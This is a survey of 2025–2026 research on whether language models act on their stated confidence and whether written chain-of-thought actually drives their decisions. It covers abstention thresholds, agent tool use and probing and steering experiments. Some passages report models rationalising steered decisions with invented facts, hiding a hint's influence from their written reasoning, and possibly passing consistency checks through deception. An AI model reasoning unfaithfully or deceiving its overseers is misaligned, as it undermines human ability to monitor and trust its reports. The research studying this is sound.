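A good probability improves a decision only if the decision depends on it. The decision should also depend on the stakes. A doctor who is 85% sure of a diagnosis might reasonably prescribe a skin cream but not operate. Researchers can test whether language models account for the stakes by keeping the questions the same and changing the penalty for a mistake. In most such experiments, the models adjusted too little. Reasoning made their answers more accurate but improved their choice of when to answer much less.

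### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong answer costs c points, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model with a probability p of being right earns pr − (1 − p)c on average by answering. This is more than zero when p(r + c) is more than c, so the model should answer if

p > c / (r + c)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the confidence threshold for answering is 8/9, or about 89%. The threshold falls to 1/9, or about 11%, if a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1. A blind guess on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right, so under the second scoring rule a model should answer every such question, however little it knows.

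Declining often leads to a loss too. If it earns s instead of nothing, the threshold becomes (c + s) / (r + c). For the company in the previous section, c was 100, r was 0 and s was −10 because a review cost 10, so the threshold was 90%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) derives the scores from a chosen threshold, τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining earns nothing, so if the model has probability p of being right, answering is worth p − τ on average. With τ at 0.85, answering gains 0.05 on average when the model has a 90% chance of being right and loses 0.05 when it has an 80% chance. Developers can use these scores as a training reward. Unlike the usual reward for correct answers, this one favors declining when the chance of being right is below τ.

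### The same questions at different stakes

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six conversational models four-option questions from medical licensing exams, the general test MMLU and the graduate science set GPQA. The prompt stated the points for right, wrong and declined answers and told the model to score as high as possible. The models always wrote out some reasoning before they answered. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the exam question with a pure gamble, in which one of four boxes held a prize. This is how often three of the models declined:

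| Points for right / wrong | Answer if p exceeds | GPT-4o, GPQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPQA | All three, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | never answer | 7% | 42% | 6% | 93–99% |
| 1 / −8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% | 97–100% |
| 1 / −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% | 98–100% |
| 4 / −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 2–8% |
| 8 / −1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0–5% |
| 1 / 0 | always answer | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

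The models declined more exam questions as the penalty for mistakes rose, although GPT-4o and Gemini hardly changed how often they declined. Even Claude answered more than half the questions in the first row, where an answer could never earn anything.

At stakes of 1 to 8, GPT-4o declined 6% of the questions when it should have declined at least 42%. Judging by its scores when it had to answer everything, it got about 52% of the questions right. A model that answers only when its chance of being right is above 89% will get at least 89% of those answers right, so GPT-4o should have answered at most 58% of the questions (0.52 / 0.89).

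The same models handled the boxes almost perfectly, so they could do the calculation. The revised version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* examined 100 responses to each task. The models calculated an expected value in 95 of the gambles but in only 4 of the exam questions, and all 4 of those calculations were correct. In the other responses they relied on intuition, which could also make them too cautious. In one response, where a correct answer gained 1 point and a wrong answer lost 8, the model was 95% confident but wrote that the potential loss outweighed the gain. The expected value of answering was actually positive, at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points.

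The boxes are also easier because the prompt gives the chance of winning as 25%, whereas with an exam question the model has to judge its own chance of being right.

### Splitting the decision into separate calls

Wu and colleagues next broke the task into three steps: solve the question, state a confidence, and decide whether to submit the answer. They tried putting all three steps into one prompt, and also making a separate call to the model for each step, passing along the answer and then the confidence. They tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on GPQA as well. These are the average points per question at stakes of 1 to 8:

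| Method | GPT-4o | Average of the six conversational models | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes not mentioned, no option to decline | −3.34 | −3.66 | −1.69 | −1.68 |
| Stakes stated | −3.21 | −3.47 | −1.74 | −1.41 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −3.29 | −3.43 | −1.94 | −1.68 |
| Three separate calls | −0.05 | −1.31 | −0.52 | −0.23 |

The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored higher mainly because they answered more questions correctly, about 70% compared with GPT-4o's 52%. Telling them the stakes helped DeepSeek-R1 a little and o3-mini not at all. Like the conversational models, they needed separate calls to avoid heavy losses. These results cover only two early reasoning models on one exam, but they suggest that training in long reasoning had not taught the models to weigh the stakes unprompted.

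The separate calls could have raised the scores in the table just by making the models more reluctant to answer, since all of those scores are below the zero a model would get by declining every question. On the easier exams, GPT-4o rose from −0.08 to 0.33 on MMLU and from 0.16 to 0.48 on the medical questions. Reluctance can't fully explain those gains, because a model can't get a positive score by declining everything. At stakes of 8 to 1, where a model should always answer, the separate calls barely lowered GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o mini became too cautious at those stakes, and its GPQA score fell from 0.32 to 0.14 of the maximum because it kept declining.

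Hiding the reasoning may have contributed to the benefit. The prompt for the confidence step included only the letter of the model's earlier answer. When Wu and colleagues added the reasoning behind that answer, calibration on MMLU worsened, and the final score was lower in 10 of 12 comparisons. This fits the finding in the previous section that a chain of thought can make its conclusion look more certain than it is.

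### Penalties of up to 100 points

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including several reasoning models. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points, so the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile ranged from 9% to 99%. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that the models mostly got wrong, they still answered almost every question.

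The models changed neither their decisions nor their stated confidence when the penalty changed. Only their decisions should have changed, because a probability shouldn't depend on the penalty for a mistake. The researchers nevertheless count the unchanged confidence as a second failure.

The clearest evidence of what reasoning did comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, which was tested with and without thinking. Thinking improved its Brier score on these questions from 0.67 to 0.42 and lowered its average confidence from 85% to 76%. With penalties of 10 or more, the threshold for answering is at least 91%, so a model with that confidence should decline most questions. It didn't, and thinking reduced the share of decisions that agreed with its stated confidence from 18% to 12%.

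When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, every model lost far fewer points. But all of them still scored below zero on Humanity's Last Exam, so declining every question would have been better. Applying the threshold for a model makes up for its failure to act on its confidence, but doesn't correct overconfidence.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured how confident GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model were in their answers to 1,000 factual questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than other factors, such as how easy it was to find relevant information. Adding an activation pattern associated with high confidence made Gemma abstain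 less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more. The models also adjusted how often they abstained when told to abstain below a stated level of confidence.

The two results are compatible because Kumaran and colleagues gave models the threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave them payoffs and left them to derive it. Models can derive the threshold, as the boxes show, but they seem to skip this step when they also have to answer a hard question. Most of the models in the abstention experiment could write only a few tokens, so they used their confidence without any written reasoning. A user who knows the stakes may therefore get better decisions by calculating the threshold and putting it in the prompt than by describing the payoffs and asking the model to reason about them.

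### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a model should decline to answer whatever the stakes. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, no model can calculate the dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, and some have no known answer. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for the missing detail or pointed out the problem.

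To measure the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the conversational models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen2.5-32B. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average than the conversational models. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training covers most, on questions from which the researchers had removed necessary information. They often made up the missing facts and solved the resulting problem.

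More reasoning didn't consistently improve abstention. As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. The chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did, so the models often flagged a problem while reasoning and then answered as if there were none. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

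The most likely cause is the training reward, which usually gives a model nothing for abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the open model Tülu 3 at successive stages of training, and it abstained less after the stage that rewarded checkable correct answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model, so the problem is partly reversible. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the smaller model that judged the responses matched human judgments only 88% of the time.

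### Testing actions against stated probabilities

The threshold is useful only to someone who knows the payoffs. If a model gives a patient a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it anyway, the decision might be a mistake, or the model might treat a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that requires no assumptions about the payoffs. They ask a model for the probability of a disease in one conversation and, in another, whether it would diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then check two conditions.

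A model's action should reveal nothing about the patient's health beyond what its stated probability reveals. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of being ill and diagnoses half of them. If 45% of the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill, compared with 15% of the others, the model's actions contain information that its stated probability leaves out.

This holds for any values that depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If P is the probability of illness and u is the value of an outcome, an action a is worth P × u(a, ill) + (1 − P) × u(a, well), which is the same for every patient with the same P. A chooser who treats two such patients differently must be doing so by chance, which doesn't help identify who is ill. The argument also covers noisy choices, including those described by the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to gambles.

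The second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. For each action, let d be its value when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is well. The average of d over the model's choices should rise with the stated probability. The researchers don't know d, so they check whether any values between 0 and 1 would make this true. Suppose they try 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. If a model rules the disease out for 80% of low-probability patients and defers on the rest, the average is 0.1. If it rules the disease out for 50% of the next group, defers on 40% and diagnoses 10%, the average is 0.3, so the condition holds between these groups.

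Yamin and colleagues applied the test to GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 patient profiles each. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers predicted each patient's health from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's action together. Including the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama, 6.2% for GPT-5 at minimal effort, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.9% for GPT-5 at high effort. The difference between the two GPT-5 settings is well within the margin of error. The second condition clearly held in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

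A model can fail the first condition without holding anything back. If its stated probability varies at random from one conversation to the next, its action is a second noisy measure of the same belief, and the two together predict better than one alone. Reducing this variation could therefore improve a model's result without making its actions match its stated probabilities more closely.

A model can also meet both conditions with wrong beliefs. Suppose it divides every correct probability by three, states the result and acts on it. It would state a 20% chance of heart disease for a patient whose actual chance is 60%, and the patient might go untreated. The conditions test whether a model's actions are consistent with its beliefs, so they can't replace checking the probabilities against what happened to patients. Yamin and colleagues add that a model capable of sophisticated deception could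 also pass.

### Naming the right tool and using another

Schmied and colleagues described a knowing-doing gap, in which a model calculated the right button but pressed another. The same kind of gap appears in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools each of 1,076 tasks required, then had them do the tasks with the tools available. They measured the gap as the share of tasks where a model named the right tools but used the wrong ones, minus the share where it named the wrong tools but used the right ones. For tasks that needed no tools, the right choice was to name and use none.

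| Model | Tasks that need tools: right in words only | Right in action only | Gap | Tasks that need no tools: right in words only | Right in action only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, conversational | 43.9% | 1.3% | 42.6 | 1.8% | 38.9% | −37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.0 | 19.9% | 13.6% | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 10.3% | 0.3% | 10.0 | 23.1% | 14.6% | 8.6 |
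| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 6.1% | 2.3% | 3.9 | 42.0% | 8.3% | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5% | 1.0% | 44.5 | 33.7% | 23.4% | 10.3 |

On tasks that need tools, thinking nearly closed the gap for Qwen3-235B. The share of tasks it completed rose from 64% to 98%. This is the strongest result in favour of reasoning in this area, but it isn't typical. Claude started with a much smaller gap, and DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a larger one than the conversational Qwen.

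On tasks that need no tools, thinking made Claude better at recognising this but no better at avoiding tool use. In 42% of cases, it correctly said that no tool was necessary and then used one anyway. This is less clearly a mistake, because checking an answer with a tool can be sensible when the check takes few resources, and Claude completed 96% of these tasks with thinking, up from 88% without it. The study counted every unnecessary call as an error, regardless of the resources it used.

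A model can also perform poorly with a gap near zero, because the two kinds of mismatch cancel out. On tasks where only some steps need a tool, GPT-4o had a gap of exactly zero but was wrong in both words and action 89% of the time. GPT-5 had a gap of 73 points on the same tasks, mostly because it was much better at naming the right tools.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, found a similar pattern with a newer reasoning model. They took 19,663 moments from agents' work, such as searching a simulated house or handling a customer's request. They then asked models for the next action and, separately, for facts about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned before answering, chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemma-4-31B, the best of 17 systems that answered without reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol had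 every fact right in 85% of its errors. This share was higher than for any non-reasoning system that chose correctly more than half the time, but only because GPT-6.1 Sol rarely misread anything. Errors with every fact right occurred in 9.9% of all its cases, compared with 15.3% for Gemma-4-31B.

A model can make such errors even when it acts on what it knows, because the facts in the questions may not determine the action. In the simulated house, one fast system mostly lacked a plan. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it correct facts raised it by at most 5. In artificial cases where the facts did determine the action, the fast systems still often chose wrongly, and a short program that combined their own factual answers recovered much of the loss.

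### Seeing a shortage coming

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests how much a model's knowledge helps it over a longer period. A model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Shipping a unit by sea usually costs $4 and takes three weeks, flying it in costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The model can't directly see whether a port is congested, a supplier is failing or demand has shifted, so it has to infer this from noisy weekly reports. Each week it writes down its assessment of these conditions and places an order.

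The skill score compares the model's total cost with that of two reference policies. A rule that restocks to a fixed level regardless of the warning signs scores 0. A program that applies Bayes' rule to the same reports, then simulates about 200 possible futures before each order, scores 1. In one game, the fixed-level rule cost $9,101, the program cost $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. The model therefore saved $562 of the $2,169 difference between the two policies, for a score of 0.26.

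| Model | Hidden problems identified | Average skill score | Weeks out of stock, problem identified | Weeks out of stock, problem missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models were about equally good at identifying problems, usually within a week, but differed widely in what they did next. Grok and DeepSeek would have saved money by ignoring the warning signs.

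The fifth column shows that all four models ran out of stock more often when they had identified the problem than when they had missed it. Severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand, so models make more of their correct diagnoses in the worst weeks. A shortage can also result from an order the model placed weeks earlier. The fourth column therefore doesn't measure how often models fail to act on a correct diagnosis. Deb and Krishnan warn about both effects and don't rank the models by the rate in that column.

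In two games, the models correctly identified a disruption but ordered too little in one case and too much in the other. Claude identified a congested port but counted 104 units in transit as usable supply, although many were stuck behind that port. It ordered nothing while its shelves were empty. DeepSeek identified a canal closure, which lasted two weeks. It fixed its shipping rates for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more, although 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. It scored −1.45 in that game.

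Deb and Krishnan attribute the losses mainly to action rather than knowledge. But naming a problem doesn't show that a model knows enough to choose the right order, which also depends on how long the problem will last. The reference program had the exact probabilities for that, while the models had only a description in words, so missing knowledge may explain some of the shortfall. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so it can't show whether more reasoning would help.

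### Beliefs and moves in a small maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b with and without reasoning in a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach the goal. At each of 3,194 steps, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to choose immediately.

The belief–action gap is how much less a move is worth than the best move, given the model's estimated belief about its position, the key and the door. This belief was estimated from the model's activations, and the value it placed on each situation was estimated from the moves it chose. Suppose the estimated belief gives an 80% chance to a situation where moving up is worth 1 point more than moving left, and a 20% chance to one where it is worth 1 point less. Moving up is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points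 more on average, so moving left has a gap of 0.6.

Reasoning lowered the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the model's position became harder to read from its activations. In situations the researchers hadn't used to develop their estimates, they could identify the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The smaller gap therefore doesn't seem to come from the model representing its position more clearly.

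The size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimated values were poor. They predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the drop could come from a better fit. The loss of position information may also be less serious than it looks, since the last few tokens before a move probably concern the move itself.

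Asking the model about its surroundings in separate calls gives more direct evidence. In three examples, the model walked into a wall after reasoning, yet correctly reported when asked that the wall blocked that direction. Three examples can't show how common this is, but they show that a model can reason at length and still choose a move ruled out by a fact it can report.

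## Whether the written reasoning produces the decision

Researchers often explain a model's choice by what it wrote beforehand. For example, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) links choices that follow expected value to reasoning in which the model treats expected value as decisive, and cautious choices to reasoning in which it dwells on other considerations. This explains the choices only if the written reasoning reflects how the model decided, which the paper states as an assumption.

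The objection is that a model may fix its choice before it starts to write. The text could then only justify that choice, so reasoning would make the explanation more coherent without making the decision any better. This objection combines three claims that need different tests:

| Claim | Test | What remains open if the claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| An observer can predict the choice before the reasoning starts | Read the coming choice from the network's activations | The reasoning may still produce the choice |
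| The model has settled on its choice by some point in the reasoning | Stop the reasoning there and ask for an answer | Different reasoning might have changed the choice |
| The reasoning has no effect on the choice | Remove or alter the reasoning and compare the choices | A larger alteration might have had an effect |

Suppose someone always calculates the average payoff of each option and picks the higher one. Anyone who knows this can predict that she will take a 70% chance of $100 over a sure $60. Her calculation still produces the choice, because if she had misread the 70% as 50%, she would have taken the $60. Another person might quickly choose the gamble but change his mind when a friend points out a mistake.

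### How researchers read and change a coming choice

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Researchers record the activations just before the reasoning starts and the choice the model later makes, then fit a weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Researchers then test the probe on new cases.

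The usual score for a probe is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly picked case in which the model chose an option than to a randomly picked case in which the model didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the choice, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model. They take the average activations from cases where the model chose one option, subtract the average from the other cases, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. Suppose the first two numbers in the activations average 2 and 1 when the model goes on to use a tool, and 1 and 3 when it doesn't. The difference is 1 and −2, so steering towards tool use at a strength of 4 adds 4 to the first number and subtracts 8 from the second. If steering changes the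 choice much more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction does, the model probably uses that information.

A signal that can be read from a model's activations isn't always effective for steering the model. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a conversational version of Qwen3-4B chose between short-term and long-term options. They could read its preference before it began to reply, most accurately in layer 26, but steering worked only weakly there and best in layers 19 to 22. *ChainSearch* (2026) likewise reports that a probe could detect whether reasoning was correct, but that steering toward correct reasoning didn't reliably improve it.

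### Choosing whether to use a tool

The best-known evidence for early decisions comes from *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and descriptions of the available tools, and recorded whether the model called a tool. Before the first token of reasoning, probes for this decision scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. The score dipped early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' early prediction matched their final one in over 80% of cases.

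An observer can therefore predict most of these choices early. Some are easy to predict because a competent model won't call a tool when none fits the request. In the remaining cases, up to a fifth, either the observer misread the model early on or the model changed its choice while reasoning.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered each model on 100 new cases in each direction. Their abstract gives a range of 7% to 79% for the share of decisions that flipped. These are the figures for the strongest steering:

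| Model and test set | Steered away from tools, thinking | Steered towards tools, thinking | Steered away, no thinking | Steered towards, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% | not available | not available |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% | not available | not available |

Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions.

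When steering changed the model's decision, the written reasoning often justified the new one. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling tools, it wrote that the user must want the volume control, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses. On When2Call, their judgments matched in 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, both judged that it had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, they judged that it had mentioned a reason not to call the tool and dismissed it.

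Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, in which the decision flips and the model then writes text to justify it. But they kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering may have changed the reasoning, which may then have led to the tool call. Thinking also made Qwen3-4B's decisions easier to flip. That would be surprising if the model had already decided before it wrote its reasoning, although thinking also gave the steering more tokens to act on.

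### Answers that don't follow from the text

Steered models sometimes give answers that don't follow from their written reasoning, which suggests that steering doesn't work only through the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five small conversational models on yes-or-no questions and had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind the resulting wrong answers. Sometimes the model invented a false premise, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion contradicted them. For example, one model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

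In those contradictory cases, the written premises didn't produce the answer. However, Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, so the steering could have changed the answer directly, which wouldn't show that the model had decided earlier.

Contradictions also occur without steering. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about proverbs, reports that 14 of Qwen 3's 113 wrong responses reached one answer in the reasoning and then gave another. Gemma 2 showed a similar knowing-doing gap in bandits, where it often calculated the right button and then pressed a different one. These cases show that a written conclusion doesn't always determine the answer, although such contradictions made up only a small share of Qwen 3's errors in the proverb study.

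### Reasoning that leaves out its cause

A chain of thought can support an answer without mentioning what caused the model to choose it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert had chosen A. If a model chose C without the hint and A with it, they counted the second response as motivated reasoning. If it chose A both times, the hint had made no difference. They tested their probes only on responses that didn't mention the hint.

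Probes that used the model's activations from before it began reasoning predicted motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. The activations therefore contained information about the hint's influence that the text didn't show.

This shows that the written reasoning was incomplete, but not that it had no effect on the answer. A hint towards A could lead a model to write more arguments for A, and those arguments could then change its answer. The hints had less influence on algebra problems than on common-sense questions, perhaps because it is harder to write a convincing derivation of a wrong number. The risk of an unstated influence is greatest for decisions that rest on loose arguments. If a buyer mentions a favourite supplier, a model might recommend that supplier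 because of the remark but give only other reasons.

### A mistake that thinking rarely corrects

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-8B on a single question, whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away should walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Thinking helped only slightly, although nine of the ten correct recommendations came from runs with thinking. An earlier test with a limit of 1,024 tokens seemed to show a larger benefit, but only because many runs stopped before giving an answer.

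Jo looked for an earlier commitment using a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, its reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. The 15 included five of the six runs that ended with the right answer, so the model being studied may have leaned towards walking until late in those runs.

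The evidence for commitment before reasoning is weaker than the title suggests. At the start of the reply, the reading was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended that way, and the increase to 10 of 16 just before the recommendation could be due to chance. Repeating the same mistake doesn't show commitment either, because a model that overlooks where the car is could reason its way to "walk" every time. In one run, the model considered that the car might already be near the car wash but didn't pursue the idea.

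### A decision that becomes readable late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found the opposite pattern in the same model, Qwen3-8B. The model followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. The probe's score was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

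The researchers also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe on that version scored 0.997 before the model replied. The method can therefore find an early decision when there is one, which makes the low scores for the reasoning version stronger evidence that it had not decided early.

The high score at the end is less informative, because a probe may detect a word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* with Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote out its reasoning on puzzles with several possible answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, their probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. However, when Qwen3-8B was thinking about general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to detect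 than the next option the model would mention. Jo's readings just before the recommendation may also reflect the words the model was about to write.

Mendi and Bent's result also depends on whether the conversations were shortened. Most of their probe tests used three-line versions. With full conversations, the probe detected a modest early signal of the decision, although the decision was still much easier to read after reasoning.

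Training a model to reason at length may make its answers depend more on the written reasoning. When Cox and colleagues repeated their test on the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, steering hardly changed its answers. On most tasks, its answers were also harder to decode before it reasoned than those of the conversational models. But Esakkiraja and colleagues steered reasoning models successfully, so training alone doesn't determine whether steering works.

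### Stopping the reasoning partway

A probe can't show what the model would do if it had to answer immediately. Researchers can test this by cutting off the chain of thought and asking for the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence for four sizes of Qwen3, and for gpt-oss-20b at two effort settings. This is how often the answer never changed, from before the first sentence to the end:

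| Task | Answer never changed (range across models and settings) |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 8–31% |

Reasoning almost never changed which tool a model picked, but it usually changed the numerical answer at least once. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied tool choice, which models may therefore be unusually likely to decide early. Even for tool choice, the effect of reasoning depends on the details of the task. Li, Yue and colleagues found that thinking made a larger Qwen3 model much more likely to use the tools it needed and complete the task.

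Difficulty seems to matter in larger models too. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, forced answers usually matched the final answer from the beginning, long before another model could identify it from the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA, forced answers started near chance and improved as the reasoning continued. Changes of direction in the text occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted substantially, so they were not merely performative.

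*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that models often settled on an answer abruptly, at a single sentence in their reasoning. Gemma 4 26B typically did so after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the task. The study included only cases where reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence, so it does not measure how often reasoning is useful.

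They describe the text after the point of commitment as having little or no influence, even when it contains checks of the answer. But a check that finds no mistake will always look unnecessary afterwards. If it had found one and changed the answer, that point would have come later. Nobody can tell in advance which checks will matter, but Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a probe indicated that the answer had settled, which cut up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy.

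### Removing or rewriting the reasoning

Reasoning does affect decisions in some tasks. In Guiomar and colleagues' button game, models used evidence much better at higher reasoning effort. In the conversation task, Qwen3-8B without reasoning spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23.2%, but the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. Ariel and colleagues showed that in studies that find no effect, the model may still have been reasoning in the comparison condition.

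These comparisons don't show that the content of the reasoning matters, because turning reasoning on might change a model's behaviour in other ways. Mendi and Bent tested this by removing the second half of the reasoning, which changed many decisions. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format, which made the model more likely to speak. But decisions stayed closer to the originals with the first half of the real reasoning than with filler, so the content had a modest effect of its own.

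Cox and colleagues found a larger effect by rewriting the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the chain of thought with dots. They also had GPT-5 make small changes to the original chain so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. On that task, a probe predicted the answers almost perfectly before the models began reasoning. Replacing the chain with dots changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, while the misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78%. The models therefore rarely needed the reasoning to reach these answers, but different reasoning could still change them.

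Leaving the answer unstated was an important precaution. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes tests in which the steps were correct but the last sentence gave a wrong answer. The models mostly repeated that answer, even though they could often solve the problem from the steps alone. A test that changes the stated conclusion may therefore measure copying instead of reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues partly avoided this problem by changing randomly chosen numbers throughout the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the point of commitment, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. The comparison isn't quite fair because in the first test they also removed everything after the point of commitment, so the model had no later text to recover from. In the second test, it still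 had the correct early steps.

Written reasoning can affect a model's decision without improving it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines models that choose driving manoeuvres from camera images. Replacing a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning lowered its navigation score from 72.1% to 11.8%, so the text affected what the model did. But models that chose the manoeuvre first and explained it afterwards performed better than models that reasoned first. The two groups were also trained differently, so the order may not fully explain the gap. Mendi and Bent similarly found that the version they trained to decide without reasoning made better decisions overall than the one that reasoned.

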